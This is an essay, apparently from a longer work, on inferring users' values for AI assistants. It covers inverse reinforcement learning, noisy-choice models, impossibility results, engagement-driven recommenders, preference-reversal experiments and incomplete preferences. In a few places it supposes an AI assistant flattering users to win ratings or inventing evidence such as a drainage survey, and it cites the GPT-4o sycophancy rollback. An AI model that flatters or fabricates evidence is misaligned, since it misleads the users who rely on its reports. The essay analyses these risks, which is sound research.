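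A judge who looks only for deceptive intent could also miss unintended errors. Training reinforces whatever earned a high rating, whether or not the system planned to mislead. The user could protect herself by approving only what she understands. She would then also reject the sound but unfamiliar method from the four-plan example, and perhaps many other good ideas whose reasons are hard to explain.

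All of this help works by giving the judge information, so it helps less when she prefers to hear that she is right. After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let qualitative concerns block a launch even when trials with users look good. This gives more weight to testers who can assess a conversation from outside it, but OpenAI then has to decide when their judgement should override users' judgement.

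## Can a user's values be inferred from choices?

If ratings reward flattery, developers could pay less attention to what users say and more to what they do. The user of the report assistant reveals something about her standards when she deletes a paragraph, rereads a table, or forwards one report to a colleague and leaves another unopened. *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals* (Milli, 2022) gives similar examples with robots. Somebody who switches a robot off in a panic shows that whatever it was about to do was very bad. Even shoes lined up by a front door are evidence, because somebody made the effort to line them up.

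Inverse reinforcement learning, which CIRL adapts, starts with a person's behaviour and looks for a reward that would make it sensible. Finding the reward can be more useful than copying the behaviour. If a driver always takes the coast road to work, a system that copies her habits can't help when the road closes, but one that has learned that she wants a short journey with few traffic lights can find another route.

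The first algorithms, from the early 2000s, searched for the reward under which a person's behaviour beat the alternatives by the widest margin. But people make mistakes, and a reward that makes every mistake look like the best choice is probably wrong. Later methods therefore assume that people usually, but not always, choose well.

### Cake 73% of the time

The most common version of this assumption is the noisy-choice model, in which the probability of picking option $a$ is

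$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\beta R(a)}}{\sum_{b} e^{\beta R(b)}}.$$

$R(a)$ is the reward that option $a$ gives the person choosing, and the sum runs over all her options. $\beta$ describes how reliably she picks the better ones. At $\beta = 0$ she chooses at random, and at a very high $\beta$ she almost always takes the best. Milli shows that many kinds of feedback fit this formula once the designers decide what the options were. For example, the options could be two drafts she is comparing, or switching a robot off and leaving it running.

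Suppose a woman is offered cake or fruit every day and takes the cake 73% of the time. With two options, the formula reduces to

$$\log \frac{P(\text{cake})}{P(\text{fruit})} = \beta\,\big(R(\text{cake}) - R(\text{fruit})\big).$$

The left side is the natural logarithm of 0.73/0.27, or about 1. Her choices therefore reveal the product of $\beta$ and the reward gap, but neither number separately:

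| $\beta$ | Reward gap (cake minus fruit) | What this would mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | She likes cake somewhat more and chooses fairly reliably |
| 0.1 | 10 | She likes cake far more and chooses carelessly |
| −1 | −1 | She likes fruit more and tends to choose what she likes less |

All three explanations predict 73%, so watching her choose another thousand desserts would not help to separate them.

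The difference between the first two is harmless if the user is equally careless about everything, because multiplying every reward by ten leaves their order unchanged. It matters when some qualities are harder to judge than others. Suppose the user of the report assistant picks the shorter of two drafts 73% of the time, and the more accurate of two drafts equally often. An assistant that assumes the same $\beta$ for both will conclude that the differences in length and accuracy matter equally to her. But length is easier to judge than accuracy. If $\beta$ is 1 for length and 0.1 for accuracy, the difference in accuracy matters ten times as much to her as the difference in length.

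If the third explanation is right, an assistant should do the opposite and bring her fruit. Temptation can produce behaviour close to what this explanation describes, even though it sounds perverse.

The noisy-choice model is especially unreliable when people make systematic mistakes. Suppose the woman prefers fruit by a gap of 1, but her café keeps the cake beside the till, so she buys cake ten days in a row. With $\beta = 1$, each cake purchase is about 2.7 times as likely from someone who prefers cake by 1 as from someone who prefers fruit by 1. A system that treats the ten choices as independent will multiply the odds that she prefers cake by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, even though the cake's position explains all ten.

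### Any reward fits any behaviour

The same difficulty arises far beyond this one formula, as Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam’s razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$. The planner is whatever turns her values into behaviour, including all her biases and limitations. Together they produce her policy:

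$$p(R) = \pi$$

An observer sees only the policy $\pi$ and has to infer both the planner $p$ and the reward function $R$. Mindermann and Armstrong assume that the observer knows $\pi$ perfectly, but even this doesn't help, because any reward function fits any behaviour. For every $R$, there is a planner that ignores $R$ and outputs $\pi$.

A woman who takes cake every single time could therefore have any of these motives:

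| What she values | How she decides | What an assistant should bring her |
|---|---|---|
| Cake | Picks what she values most | Cake |
| Fruit | Takes whatever is nearest | Fruit |
| Fruit | Picks what she values least | Fruit |
| Doing exactly what she does | Picks what she values most | Cake, and a repeat of all her other habits |
| Nothing | Follows a fixed routine | Anything |

Researchers already knew of other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning. For example, two rewards can lead to the same behaviour in one setting, but watching a perfectly rational person in enough settings would distinguish them. When the person may be irrational, more settings may not help. Mindermann and Armstrong also show how large the assistant's regret can be, meaning the reward its policy loses compared with the best possible policy. Whatever policy the assistant adopts, some reward function that fits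 the person's behaviour would make its regret at least half of the worst possible.

Scientists face a similar problem, since many theories fit any set of data, and they usually prefer the simplest theory. Mindermann and Armstrong test whether this principle, Occam's razor, would help infer a person's values from her choices. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. One might expect this measure to favour a more sensible explanation over "she always picks what she values least".

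Choosing the simplest explanation of a user's behaviour doesn't reveal her values. An explanation consists of a reward and a planner, and running the planner on the reward gives her policy. Every explanation therefore contains enough information to reproduce the policy, so it can't be much shorter than a description of the policy. Some absurd explanations are hardly longer than that description. For example, "She gets a reward of 1 for whatever she does, and she maximises reward" is the policy plus a line or two of code. A sensible explanation can also be reversed with very little extra code, by putting a minus sign in front of both the reward and the planner. The signs cancel, so the behaviour stays the same, and an observer who goes by simplicity can't tell whether she loves cake or hates it.

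Mindermann and Armstrong think the true explanation is longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify how strong each bias is. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and this effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A true explanation would have to specify how much of someone's offer for the chocolate came from the irrelevant number and how much from wanting chocolate. They present this claim as a conjecture, which they argue for but don't prove. Most of the result holds without it, because simplicity would still give no reason to prefer the true explanation if it were just as short as the absurd ones.

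The length of a program also depends on the programming language. Somebody could design a language in which the true explanation is one character long, but only if they already knew that explanation. The theorem covers languages that, like ordinary ones, can briefly express operations such as adding a minus sign.

### What people assume about each other

An observer can break the tie with what Mindermann and Armstrong call a normative assumption, a claim about the reward or the planner that no observation of behaviour could establish. Requiring $\beta$ to be positive is one, and it eliminates the woman who tends to choose what she likes less. Another might be that when people regret a choice soon afterwards, the choice was a mistake. In terms of probability, the observer needs to know how likely the behaviour is under each reward:

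$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_{p} P(\pi \mid R, p)\,P(p)$$

The last term is the probability of each way of deciding, before the observer has seen any behaviour. Normative assumptions supply it.

One reply is that people interpret each other all the time without this trouble. If you see a man patting his pockets outside a locked door, you know he didn't mean to lock himself out. According to *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021), even 18-month-old infants seem to allow for people's mistakes when working out what those people want, which lets the infants help them.

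Mindermann and Armstrong accept this, but point out that their theorem applies to human observers too. If people often reach the same conclusions about each other, they must share assumptions beyond a preference for simple explanations. The reply therefore shows that usable assumptions exist, which is encouraging for designers, but it doesn't show that a machine could infer values without them.

People also agree less in harder cases. Mindermann and Armstrong cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Another study used the Allais paradox, a set of choices between gambles in which many people violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom. Participants disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds when they heard an argument for the other side. If the user of the report assistant always skips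 the chapter on costs, two colleagues who know her well might disagree about whether she finds it boring, trusts the assistant to get it right, or is avoiding bad news.

A system might learn the shared assumptions from what people write about each other, since remarks like "he only said it because he was tired" rely on them. But the system would have to treat such remarks as evidence about motives, when they could equally be treated as more behaviour to explain. Treating them as evidence is itself a normative assumption, though a fairly modest one.

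Filan (2020) interviews the researcher Rohin Shah about the practical options. Designers can assume that people pursue their goals optimally, which is false, or specify exactly how people fall short, which nobody knows. Shah tried to learn people's errors and goals at the same time. Mindermann and Armstrong describe a promising method of this sort, in which a learned planner starts as noisily rational and then adapts to fit a person with systematic biases. This starting point steers the method towards sensible explanations rather than absurd ones.

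### Unlimited data

Christiano reaches a similar conclusion by making the problem as easy as he can. He imagines unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, including her answer to every possible question. The task is to find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what she wants. He calls this the "easy goal inference problem" and thinks it remains wide open.

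His argument concerns systems that are supposed to do better than the person they learn from. Suppose an assistant learns chess from the games of a weak player. With enough data, it can predict each of her moves, including the ones that lose her queen. If it plays the moves it predicts, it will play as badly as she does. To play better, it has to know that she was trying to win and that losing the queen was a mistake. The rules of chess settle this, but for the flood report the assistant needs a model of the user's errors to decide which parts of her behaviour to keep.

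More data improves predictions, but a system can predict an error perfectly without classifying it as one, so developers can't train the error model in the usual way, by testing whether its predictions are accurate. Christiano adds that people are not simply rational agents who make small random errors. He thinks the most likely principled answer to what the human brain is optimising is something like "reproductive success", which isn't what people want an assistant to pursue for them.

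He allows that inference works in narrow domains where people behave almost rationally and a simple model of error is roughly right. Driving from one place to another is such a domain, but designing a city isn't. Writing the flood report involves both kinds of choice. An assistant can safely assume that the user's spelling mistakes are mistakes, but she may have good reasons for playing down a risk that the assistant would have stressed.

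Mindermann and Armstrong are more hopeful than Christiano. They think a few simple assumptions might be enough to infer the rest from the data. Christiano suspects that describing how people depart from rationality is no easier than writing down a complete model of human behaviour.

### Chips and salad

Recommender systems, which select the posts and videos in a feed, already infer what people want from their behaviour on an enormous scale. They mostly rely on engagement, meaning clicks, shares, likes and time spent. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform that relies on engagement to a party host whose guest has nearly emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host could refill the bowl because she loves them, or move it out of reach because she can't stop eating them. If the bowl held salad, refilling it would be the right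 choice.

They model the user as two selves. One is impulsive and simply reacts to the latest item. The other thinks ahead, and the model counts its preferences as what she really wants. While she is still interested, each item is worth $\bar v$ to the reflective self on average, and viewing it costs her $W$, the value of whatever else she could be doing. After each item, she stays interested with probability $q$. Once her interest has gone, further items are worth nothing to her. But each item also has a probability $p$ of being so moreish that she moves on to the next without deciding anything. The expected length of her session, $T$, and its expected worth to her, $S$, are

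$$\mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p} \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}[S] = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

The second terms come from the items she views after she has stopped enjoying them. If $S$ would be negative, the reflective self never opens the app, so both numbers are zero.

With invented values of $\bar v = 2$, $W = 1$ and $q = 0.9$, making the content more moreish has these effects:

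| Moreishness $p$ | Items viewed | Worth to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 10/11 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

A platform that maximises session length will stop at 20 items, where the user gains nothing from her visit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising session length always leaves the user with no gain when only moreishness changes. If the platform goes slightly past this point, its most engaged users suddenly quit.

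The platform could also have reached 20 items by making the content interesting for longer. With no moreishness and $q = 0.95$, the user views 20 items and the session is worth 20 to her. The platform sees the same average session length in both cases. Moreishness is not always bad, because content that is hard to put down may also be more enjoyable. If $\bar v$ rises with moreishness as $2 + 0.4p$, the session's value to her peaks at 11 when $p = 0.5$.

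The platform in this model is meant only to serve the user's welfare, and it harms her only because it treats her behaviour as a preference. This makes the model a useful test of the method, though it is a theory without supporting data. The model also counts only the reflective self's preferences as real. That is a normative assumption, and someone who thinks people often judge their own pleasures too harshly might reject it.

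Choices a person makes before she is tempted can help identify what her reflective self wants. Milli analyses a person who first picks a menu and later picks an item from it. Someone who is never tempted gains nothing from a shorter menu, so if a person chooses a café that sells only fruit over one that also sells cake, she probably expects the cake to tempt her and would rather avoid it. Milli shows that comparisons between menus are enough to recover her preferences between menus, but what she finally eats is not. For $n$ items, the number of comparisons needed grows in proportion to $n^2 \log n$, or $n \log n$ for an approximate answer. The method works only if the person foresees what will tempt her.

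### What 806 Twitter users wanted to see

Researchers can measure how far clicks differ from what people say they want. For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 users of Twitter, now called X, in February 2023. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets and asked people how each tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

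The results below compare Twitter's ranking with the most recent tweets, in standard deviations:

| Outcome | Effect of engagement ranking |
|---|---|
| Wanting to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political only | −0.18 |
| Anger expressed, all topics | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political only | +0.75 |
| Readers' view of their political opponents | −0.17 |

Twitter's own tests had found that ranking tweets by engagement made people spend more time on the platform. Yet people said they wanted the tweets it selected only very slightly more than a plain list of recent tweets, and they wanted the political tweets it selected less than those in the plain list. Clicks therefore carry some information about what people want. They are misleading mainly for content that provokes people, who pay attention to it without approving of it.

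The researchers then re-ranked each person's roughly 20 tweets by whether that person had said they wanted to see more like them. The new selection was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it had fewer tweets from the other political side. Attacks on the reader's own side became rarer, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. A feed that gives people what they ask for may therefore confirm what they already believe, much as a report assistant trained on ratings does.

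This re-ranking drew on very few tweets, half of which Twitter had already selected for engagement. A larger pool might have included civil tweets from the other side that people would have welcomed. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the experiment captured their feeds at a single moment. A longer experiment, reported by Northwestern University (2026) in May, compared three feeds over two months and about 20 million posts, with weekly surveys. One feed that gave less prominence to toxic posts and extremely prolific posters reduced exposure to toxic content without reducing people's enjoyment of the platform. Its designers had decided themselves that toxicity was bad, rather than inferring this from users' choices.

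### One explicit signal

People click constantly but rarely answer surveys, so platforms can't simply replace clicks with stated preferences. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) uses a rare but clear signal, called the anchor, to interpret the others. On Twitter, the anchor was pressing "See less often" on a notification. The researchers assumed that nobody presses it on something they value.

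For example, suppose users receive 1,000 notifications and value half of them. They reply to 100 of the 1,000, but to only 4% of those on which they press "See less often". Since they value none of the notifications they mark this way, we can estimate that they reply to 4% of all the notifications they don't value, or 20 of 500. The other 80 replies would then be to notifications they value. A reply therefore suggests an 80% chance that the user values the notification, and nobody had to decide in advance how much a reply should count.

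The calculation assumes that replying and pressing the button are related only through whether the user values the notification. Clicking breaks this assumption, because people often click on a notification to see what it is before rejecting it. Suppose they click on 400 of the 1,000 notifications overall, but on 60% of the ones they reject. The same method would attribute 300 of the 400 clicks to unvalued notifications, so a click would appear to be evidence against value.

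Milli, Belli and Hardt ran into this problem with data from millions of users. Their first realistic model had no link between opening a notification and pressing the button. Once they added the link, the estimates changed dramatically:

| What the user did | Probability of value without the link | With the link |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked on the notification | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Watched a video | 0.25 | 0.77 |
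| Replied | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| Lingered for over 12 seconds | 0.25 | 0.95 |

The starting probability was 0.5, so in the first model most behaviour counted against a notification. The researchers noticed this because the results contradicted their expectations, and they judged the corrected model mainly by whether its results looked reasonable. That check is sensible, but it relies on the designers' own view of what people value. The model also depends on rough guesses, such as that users valued none of the notifications sent at random. The researchers suggest surveys as a further test.

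The choice of anchor also needs care. People marked tweets as favourites to bookmark them or end a conversation, as well as to show strong approval. For the report assistant, a button marked "never cite this source again" might be a good anchor. It would show which sources the user rejects after seeing them, though not which she would reject if she knew more.

### Values inferred from other values

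All of these methods learn about things the user has had a chance to choose or reject. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) uses the term "value generalisation problem" for the problem of inferring what people value beyond those things. For example, he values not having a scorpion in his bedroom, but he has never had the opportunity to show it by running away from one.

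Examples alone can't settle which category a person has in mind. In 2001, Hibbard proposed training machines to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and then rewarding the machines for producing it. Yudkowsky objects in *Magical Categories* that photographs labelled "smile" or "not a smile" fit a category that includes microscopic smiley faces just as well as one that excludes them. People find it obvious that the microscopic faces don't count, but only because they know what they wanted the category for.

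That knowledge is roughly what de Font-Reaulx proposes to give the machine. People can predict that a stranger would not want a scorpion in his bedroom, because they know that he values his health and that scorpions threaten it. Many values serve other values in this way. If Miriam wants to avoid the flu and believes that a vaccine would help, an observer can infer that she values being vaccinated. The value of an outcome $o$ is then its own intrinsic value $r(o)$, plus the difference it makes to other outcomes that she cares about:

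$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_{i} \text{Impact}(o, x_i)$$

The impact of $o$ on $x$ is the expected value of how $x$ turns out if $o$ happens, minus that expected value if $o$ doesn't happen. Suppose having the flu is worth −100 to Miriam and avoiding it is worth 0. If she thinks the vaccine cuts her risk from 10% to 4%, being vaccinated is worth $-4 - (-10) = 6$ to her. If she believed she was already immune, being vaccinated would be worth 0 to her.

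Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning could miss this. After watching Miriam get vaccinated, it might conclude that she finds vaccination rewarding in itself. An assistant that had learned this would keep booking her appointments after the flu had disappeared. The report assistant could make better use of the structure. If it knows that the user wants the city to spend its money where the floods will be worst, it can infer that she would object to an invented drainage survey, even if she has never mentioned one.

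The proposal assumes that people's values really are related in this way. De Font-Reaulx cites a large body of neuroscience in support but offers no working system. The method also requires knowing what the person believes, because the formula uses her probabilities. The machine must start from some basic values too, and it has to infer these from behaviour, so Mindermann and Armstrong's result applies to them in full. Yudkowsky's essay suggests a further limit. Life support raised moral questions about patients who were neither clearly living nor clearly dead, and he argues that examples from ancient Greece could not have answered them. Someone facing such a question may have to work out what she values, and her existing values may not determine the answer.

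De Font-Reaulx leaves open what a system should do when a value rests on a false belief. His example is a person who values smoking only because he thinks it is harmless. The formula gives smoking a high value if the system uses the smoker's probabilities and a low one if it uses accurate probabilities. His choices can't show which probabilities the system should use.

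## Do users have settled values for questions to reveal?

A user's choices alone can't establish what she values, so an assistant might ask her. Most designs treat a question as a measurement of existing values. If the user already values one draft of the flood report more than another, her answer reveals this with some error, and better questions should bring the assistant closer to her values. But many psychologists think people often form a preference only when they are asked for one, from whatever considerations the question brings to mind. In that case, two equally good questions can get different answers, and no fact about the user determines which is right.

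One way to compare these views is to ask the same people about the same options in two different ways.

### The safer bet and the higher price

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, did this with pairs of bets. In one pair, the safe bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The risky bet offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. On average, the safe bet pays $3.95 and the risky one $3.94.

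In the first experiment, 173 students chose the bet they would rather play from each pair. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time, imagined owning a ticket for each, and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. Somebody who values one bet more should both choose it and ask more for it. But 127 of the students (73%) asked more for the risky bet in every pair where they had chosen the safe one. Indifference doesn't explain this, because students who reversed themselves in this way had rated their preference for the safe bet at 3.1 on average, on a scale from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong), about the same as students whose choices and prices agreed.

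People usually ask more for something they own than they would pay to get it, which might have inflated the prices of the risky bets. In the second experiment, students therefore gave the highest price they would pay for each bet. The third experiment tested whether carelessness explained the results. Each of 14 students saw every pair three times, with a reminder of his earlier answers before the third time, and then played the bets on a roulette wheel for real money. To encourage honest selling prices, the experimenter spun the wheel to produce an offer for each bet. If the offer was at least as high as the student's price, he sold the bet for the amount of the offer. Otherwise, he played it. A student who asks $8 for a bet worth $5 to him will miss an offer of $6, so exaggerating can only cost him money.

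The percentages below, calculated from the published results, show how often students priced the other bet higher after choosing the safe or the risky one:

| Experiment | Students | After choosing the safe bet | After choosing the risky bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling prices, imaginary bets | 173 | 83% | 6% |
| Buying prices, imaginary bets | 66 | 51% | 27% |
| Selling prices, real bets | 14 | 56% | 11% |

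Reversals were less common with buying prices and real money, but they leaned too strongly in one direction to be random mistakes. The second experiment suggests a reason for this pattern. The size of the prize affected the students' prices but not their choices, while the size of the possible loss affected their choices but not their prices. Lichtenstein and Slovic think people price a bet by starting with the amount they could win and adjusting it down for everything else, whereas choosing between two bets offers no such starting point. They add that one need not call the behaviour irrational.

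Lichtenstein and Slovic later repeated the work with gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. The gamblers also reversed their preferences, even on bets that lose money on average (*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*). The economists Grether and Plott varied the method to see whether the effect would disappear, and it did not (*Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, 1979). They even reported that paying people according to their answers made reversals more common, although later work questions the measure behind that conclusion.

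Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman, in *The causes of preference reversal*, conclude that most reversals occur because the method of asking changes the answer, and especially because people overprice bets with a small chance of a large prize. Their explanation is that a feature counts for more when the answer uses the same units, so a prize in dollars counts for more when people are asked for a price in dollars. Fewer reversals occur because people's preferences run in circles, which would break the transitivity axiom but leave each preference real.

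### What a reward model would learn from the bets

Suppose one user chooses the safe bet 73% of the time, and names a higher price for the risky bet 73% of the time. Developers fit the noisy-choice model with $\beta = 1$, and treat each pair of prices as a vote for the bet with the higher one. The reward model's estimate then depends on the mixture of questions:

| Questions asked | Learned reward gap (safe minus risky) |
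|---|---|
| Choices only | 1 |
| Prices only | −1 |
| Equal numbers of each | 0 |
| Three choices for every pair of prices | about 0.47 |

More data makes each estimate more precise but doesn't make the estimates agree. The third row is perhaps the most misleading, because it describes someone who doesn't care which bet she gets, while the actual user cares in both conversations.

People don't put prices on flood reports, but other questions could have a similar effect. If the assistant asks how many pages the user would cut from each draft, length will probably weigh more in her answers than if it asks which draft she would send to the mayor. Ratings and choices may agree better than either agrees with prices. Lichtenstein and Slovic had found earlier that ratings of a bet's attractiveness depended mainly on the odds, as choices did. A developer who checked ratings against choices would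 therefore have been reassured by their agreement and missed the conflict with prices.

### Practice and feedback

Defenders of settled preferences can point out that most people in these experiments had never priced a gamble before. Perhaps they had stable preferences, or could have found them quickly, but needed practice at expressing them. Grether and Cox (1996), in *The preference reversal phenomenon*, tested whether incentives, repetition, feedback and trading in a market affect reversals. According to Collins and James (2015), Grether and Cox made reversals less frequent, whereas Grether and Plott's variations had not removed them. In repeated auctions, people's opening prices produced the usual reversals, but by the end the reversals were much smaller in dollar terms. Some studies also found that after repetition and feedback, the remaining reversals went equally often in both directions,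 as one would expect if people had stable preferences but sometimes made mistakes.

These results are good evidence against the idea that people's answers depend entirely on the question, but they don't show that the final preference was there from the beginning. A trader who stops overpricing risky bets may have discovered what they were worth to her all along, or she may have learned from the market to think about bets in a particular way. Her prices would settle down in either case.

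The conditions are also hard to reproduce for the flood report. A trader prices similar bets repeatedly and soon finds out what each one paid. The user reads a few reports a month, each on a different subject, and may never learn which draft would have served the city better. Her taste in sentence length could become stable through practice, because she sees the result as soon as she reads it. But she gets almost no such feedback on her judgement of how much a report should say about unlikely disasters.

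### Pie, sorbet and whipped cream

Even a user who answers consistently may not have a complete ranking of the options. In *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, Goodman (2021) defends the philosopher Ruth Chang's claim that two options can be "on a par", meaning that they are comparable but neither is better and they are not equally good.

Chang gives the example of choosing between apple pie and lemon sorbet on taste alone. The chooser has tried both and finds neither tastier. If they were exactly equal in taste, any small improvement to one should make it the tastier of the two. She likes the pie better with whipped cream, yet she may still not find pie with cream tastier than the sorbet. In that case, the plain pie and the sorbet were not equal in taste either.

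A utility function $u$ can't represent this. It has to give the pie, $A$, a higher number than the sorbet, $B$, a lower number or the same one. The first two contradict her judgement that neither is tastier. If the numbers are the same, then for pie with cream, $A^+$,

$$u(A) = u(B) \;\text{ and }\; u(A^+) > u(A) \quad\Rightarrow\quad u(A^+) > u(B),$$

which contradicts her judgement that cream doesn't decide it.

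A choice can be easy even without a common unit for comparing the options. Nobody can measure how much more someone enjoys falling in love than watching television, but few people would struggle to choose between them. Chang also denies that the options in a hard choice are impossible to compare, because people often conclude, reasonably, that they have most reason to take one of them. In her view, a person whose reasons have run out can create a new one by committing to some feature of an option.

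Suppose one draft of the flood report is more candid and the other more useful, and the user finds them on a par. When she picks the candid draft, she may be deciding to put candour first from then on. A reward model will record the choice as evidence that she already ranked candour higher. Goodman concludes that AI can't and shouldn't resolve such choices, because only a person can make the commitment. He adds that hard choices need not be important, and that there is no obvious way to predict where a person will face one.

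The most obvious defence of utility functions is that the chooser doesn't know her own tastes precisely. A kitchen scale accurate to 10 grams can't show which of two similar bags of flour is heavier, and adding a gram to one bag won't change the reading, but both bags still have a weight. Similarly, in the noisy-choice model, if pie and sorbet have equal rewards and cream adds 0.1, then with $\beta = 1$ she will choose pie with cream over sorbet about 52% of the time, so the cream would hardly feel decisive. To explain why she is sure that cream improves the pie, the model also needs her uncertainty about the pie to cancel out when both options contain it.

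Chang answers that nobody knows better than the chooser how a dessert tastes to her. The betting experiments weaken this answer a little, since they show people reporting firm preferences that reverse when the question changes. But the experiments involve odds and money, which are harder to judge than taste. Observing more choices is unlikely to resolve the dispute, because a person who picks freely between options on a par could also take the pie 52% of the time.

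A more practical reply is that a utility function only has to be a good approximation. If two drafts are nearly tied, the user loses little whichever one the assistant picks. This is fair for a single decision, but less convincing for a system that optimises hard, because trivial details can determine the choice when the tie is false. After a single comma was corrected in the candid draft, the assistant would pick it every time and have no reason to ask the user.

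Defenders also argue that gaps in a ranking leave a person open to exploitation. Someone might swap pie with cream for sorbet, since she ranks neither above the other, and then swap the sorbet for plain pie, which is worse than what she started with. But she can avoid this without filling the gaps in her ranking, by remembering what she gave up and refusing the second swap.

Designers could represent such gaps by giving each option several scores. If the candid draft scores 8 for candour and 5 for usefulness, and the other scores 5 and 8, neither is better on both. A clearer map might raise the candid draft's usefulness to 5.5, which would improve it without making it better than the other draft, as in Chang's example. The system can use these scores to tell when it should stop and ask, but not whether the drafts are on a par or impossible to compare.

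### The case against preferences as the target

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that designers should stop treating preferences as the thing to satisfy. They cite experiments showing that people have incomplete preferences, which a utility function can at best approximate. Their larger objection is that a preference ranks one option above another without giving the reason, so it is a poor guide to how the same person would judge another pair of options.

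They propose modelling a decision in three stages. First, the person evaluates each option by separate standards, such as honesty or helpfulness. These standards mix description with approval, and applying them can take work. Judging whether a report is novel, for example, requires comparing it with what people already know. Next, she weighs the standards against each other as far as she can in that situation, which may leave some options unranked. Finally, she decides. Preferences form in the second stage, so they can change with the situation even if the standards don't. For example, the user might put accuracy first for the city council and clarity first for a public meeting.

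On this account, a user can have fairly settled standards and still construct each preference on the spot, which is a middle position between the two views of questions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues grant that people don't go through all three stages every time, since habit often replaces them.

If a user's preferences shift between situations, it is unclear which ones an assistant should satisfy. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would keep reward learning for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade off their values against each other. They propose that a general assistant instead follow the standards of a good assistant, and that other systems follow standards that fit their roles, with the people affected agreeing on those standards. The assistant then shouldn't invent a drainage survey, no matter how much the user likes the result, because a good assistant doesn't invent evidence.

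The proposal deals well with flattery and deception, where most people would agree about the standard. It helps less with the many decisions that good assistants could reasonably make differently, such as how long a report should be, so the assistant still has to find out what the user wants. It also gives some of the user's authority to whoever negotiates the standards, and a user with unusual values might object.

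### Values as concepts that feel good or bad

Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, agrees that preferences make a poor definition of values, mainly because they ignore what happens inside the person. In one psychological task, children know they will receive the sweets on whichever tray they *don't* point at. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with five sweets and get the tray with two, so their choices suggest that they prefer fewer sweets. Preferences also offer no guidance when the world changes. American law once gave landowners unlimited control of everything above their land. When aeroplanes arrived, Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. Someone who knew only that landowners preferred unlimited control could not have seen that planes overhead would do them little harm.

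Sotala's alternative starts from the meaning of "value" in reinforcement learning, a prediction of future reward. He suggests that the brain learns concepts that group situations in which a person has been rewarded, and stores the prediction partly as a good or bad feeling attached to the concept. In his account, these concepts are the person's values. Someone attacked on a particular street may come to dread walking there, much as a learning program lowers its scores for states that lead to a bad one.

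A value learner built on this idea would first find out what the user experiences as rewarding, from food to moral approval. It would then map her concepts and the feelings attached to them, and use the map to rank outcomes. For an unfamiliar outcome, it would predict how rewarding her life would be under those conditions, and so how much she would come to value it. To avoid rewriting her mind so that she enjoys everything, it would check its own plans against her present values and drop any that conflict with them.

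Under this definition, a person can have real values without a settled ranking. Her feelings about two concepts can conflict, and she may resolve the conflict by thinking about each side until one feels right. The losing feeling may then weaken, which affects how she resolves the next dilemma. Sotala points out that the order in which she considers the dilemmas could therefore determine which values she ends up with. An assistant that asks her about cost before safety might leave her with different values from one that asks about safety first.

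Sotala presents all this as preliminary. He admits the theory is too vague to make new predictions and doesn't fully explain why people act against their own higher goals. He concentrates on what people like rather than what they crave, because liking seems closer to what matters to them. This choice is another normative assumption, though many people would accept it.

### Five ways to ask

Developers still have to choose a way of asking, and each way assumes something about the user:

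| Method | What the user does | What the method assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | Marks each draft out of ten | A seven means the same for every draft and on every day |
| Comparisons | Picks the better of two drafts | One is better, or they are equal |
| Hypothetical behaviour | Judges something the system has only imagined | She would judge the real thing the same way |
| Reasons and written principles | Explains a judgement or states a rule | The explanation matches her standard and covers new cases |
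| Interviews led by a language model | Answers follow-up questions | The questions clarify her standard without replacing it |

Answers can vary between people or within one person. If different people give different answers, a reward model trained on all of them may suit nobody, but each person's own values could be perfectly stable. If one person gives different answers on different days, either her values are unsettled or the method is unreliable. The two cases are easy to confuse because it is much harder to ask one person ten times than to ask ten people once.

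Written criteria can change a verdict as much as prices change the ranking of bets. In experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, language-model judges with and without a rubric preferred opposite systems. This isn't direct evidence about people, but a user who grades the flood report against her own checklist could easily reach a different verdict than if she just read it.

People may also invent reasons for a judgement after making it. Sotala describes work by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who asked people about a story in which adult siblings secretly sleep together once, using two kinds of contraception. Most people immediately said that it was wrong. Many then cited the risk of birth defects, which the story was written to exclude. An assistant that took this reason literally would conclude that these people didn't object to what the siblings did, even though they had just called it wrong.

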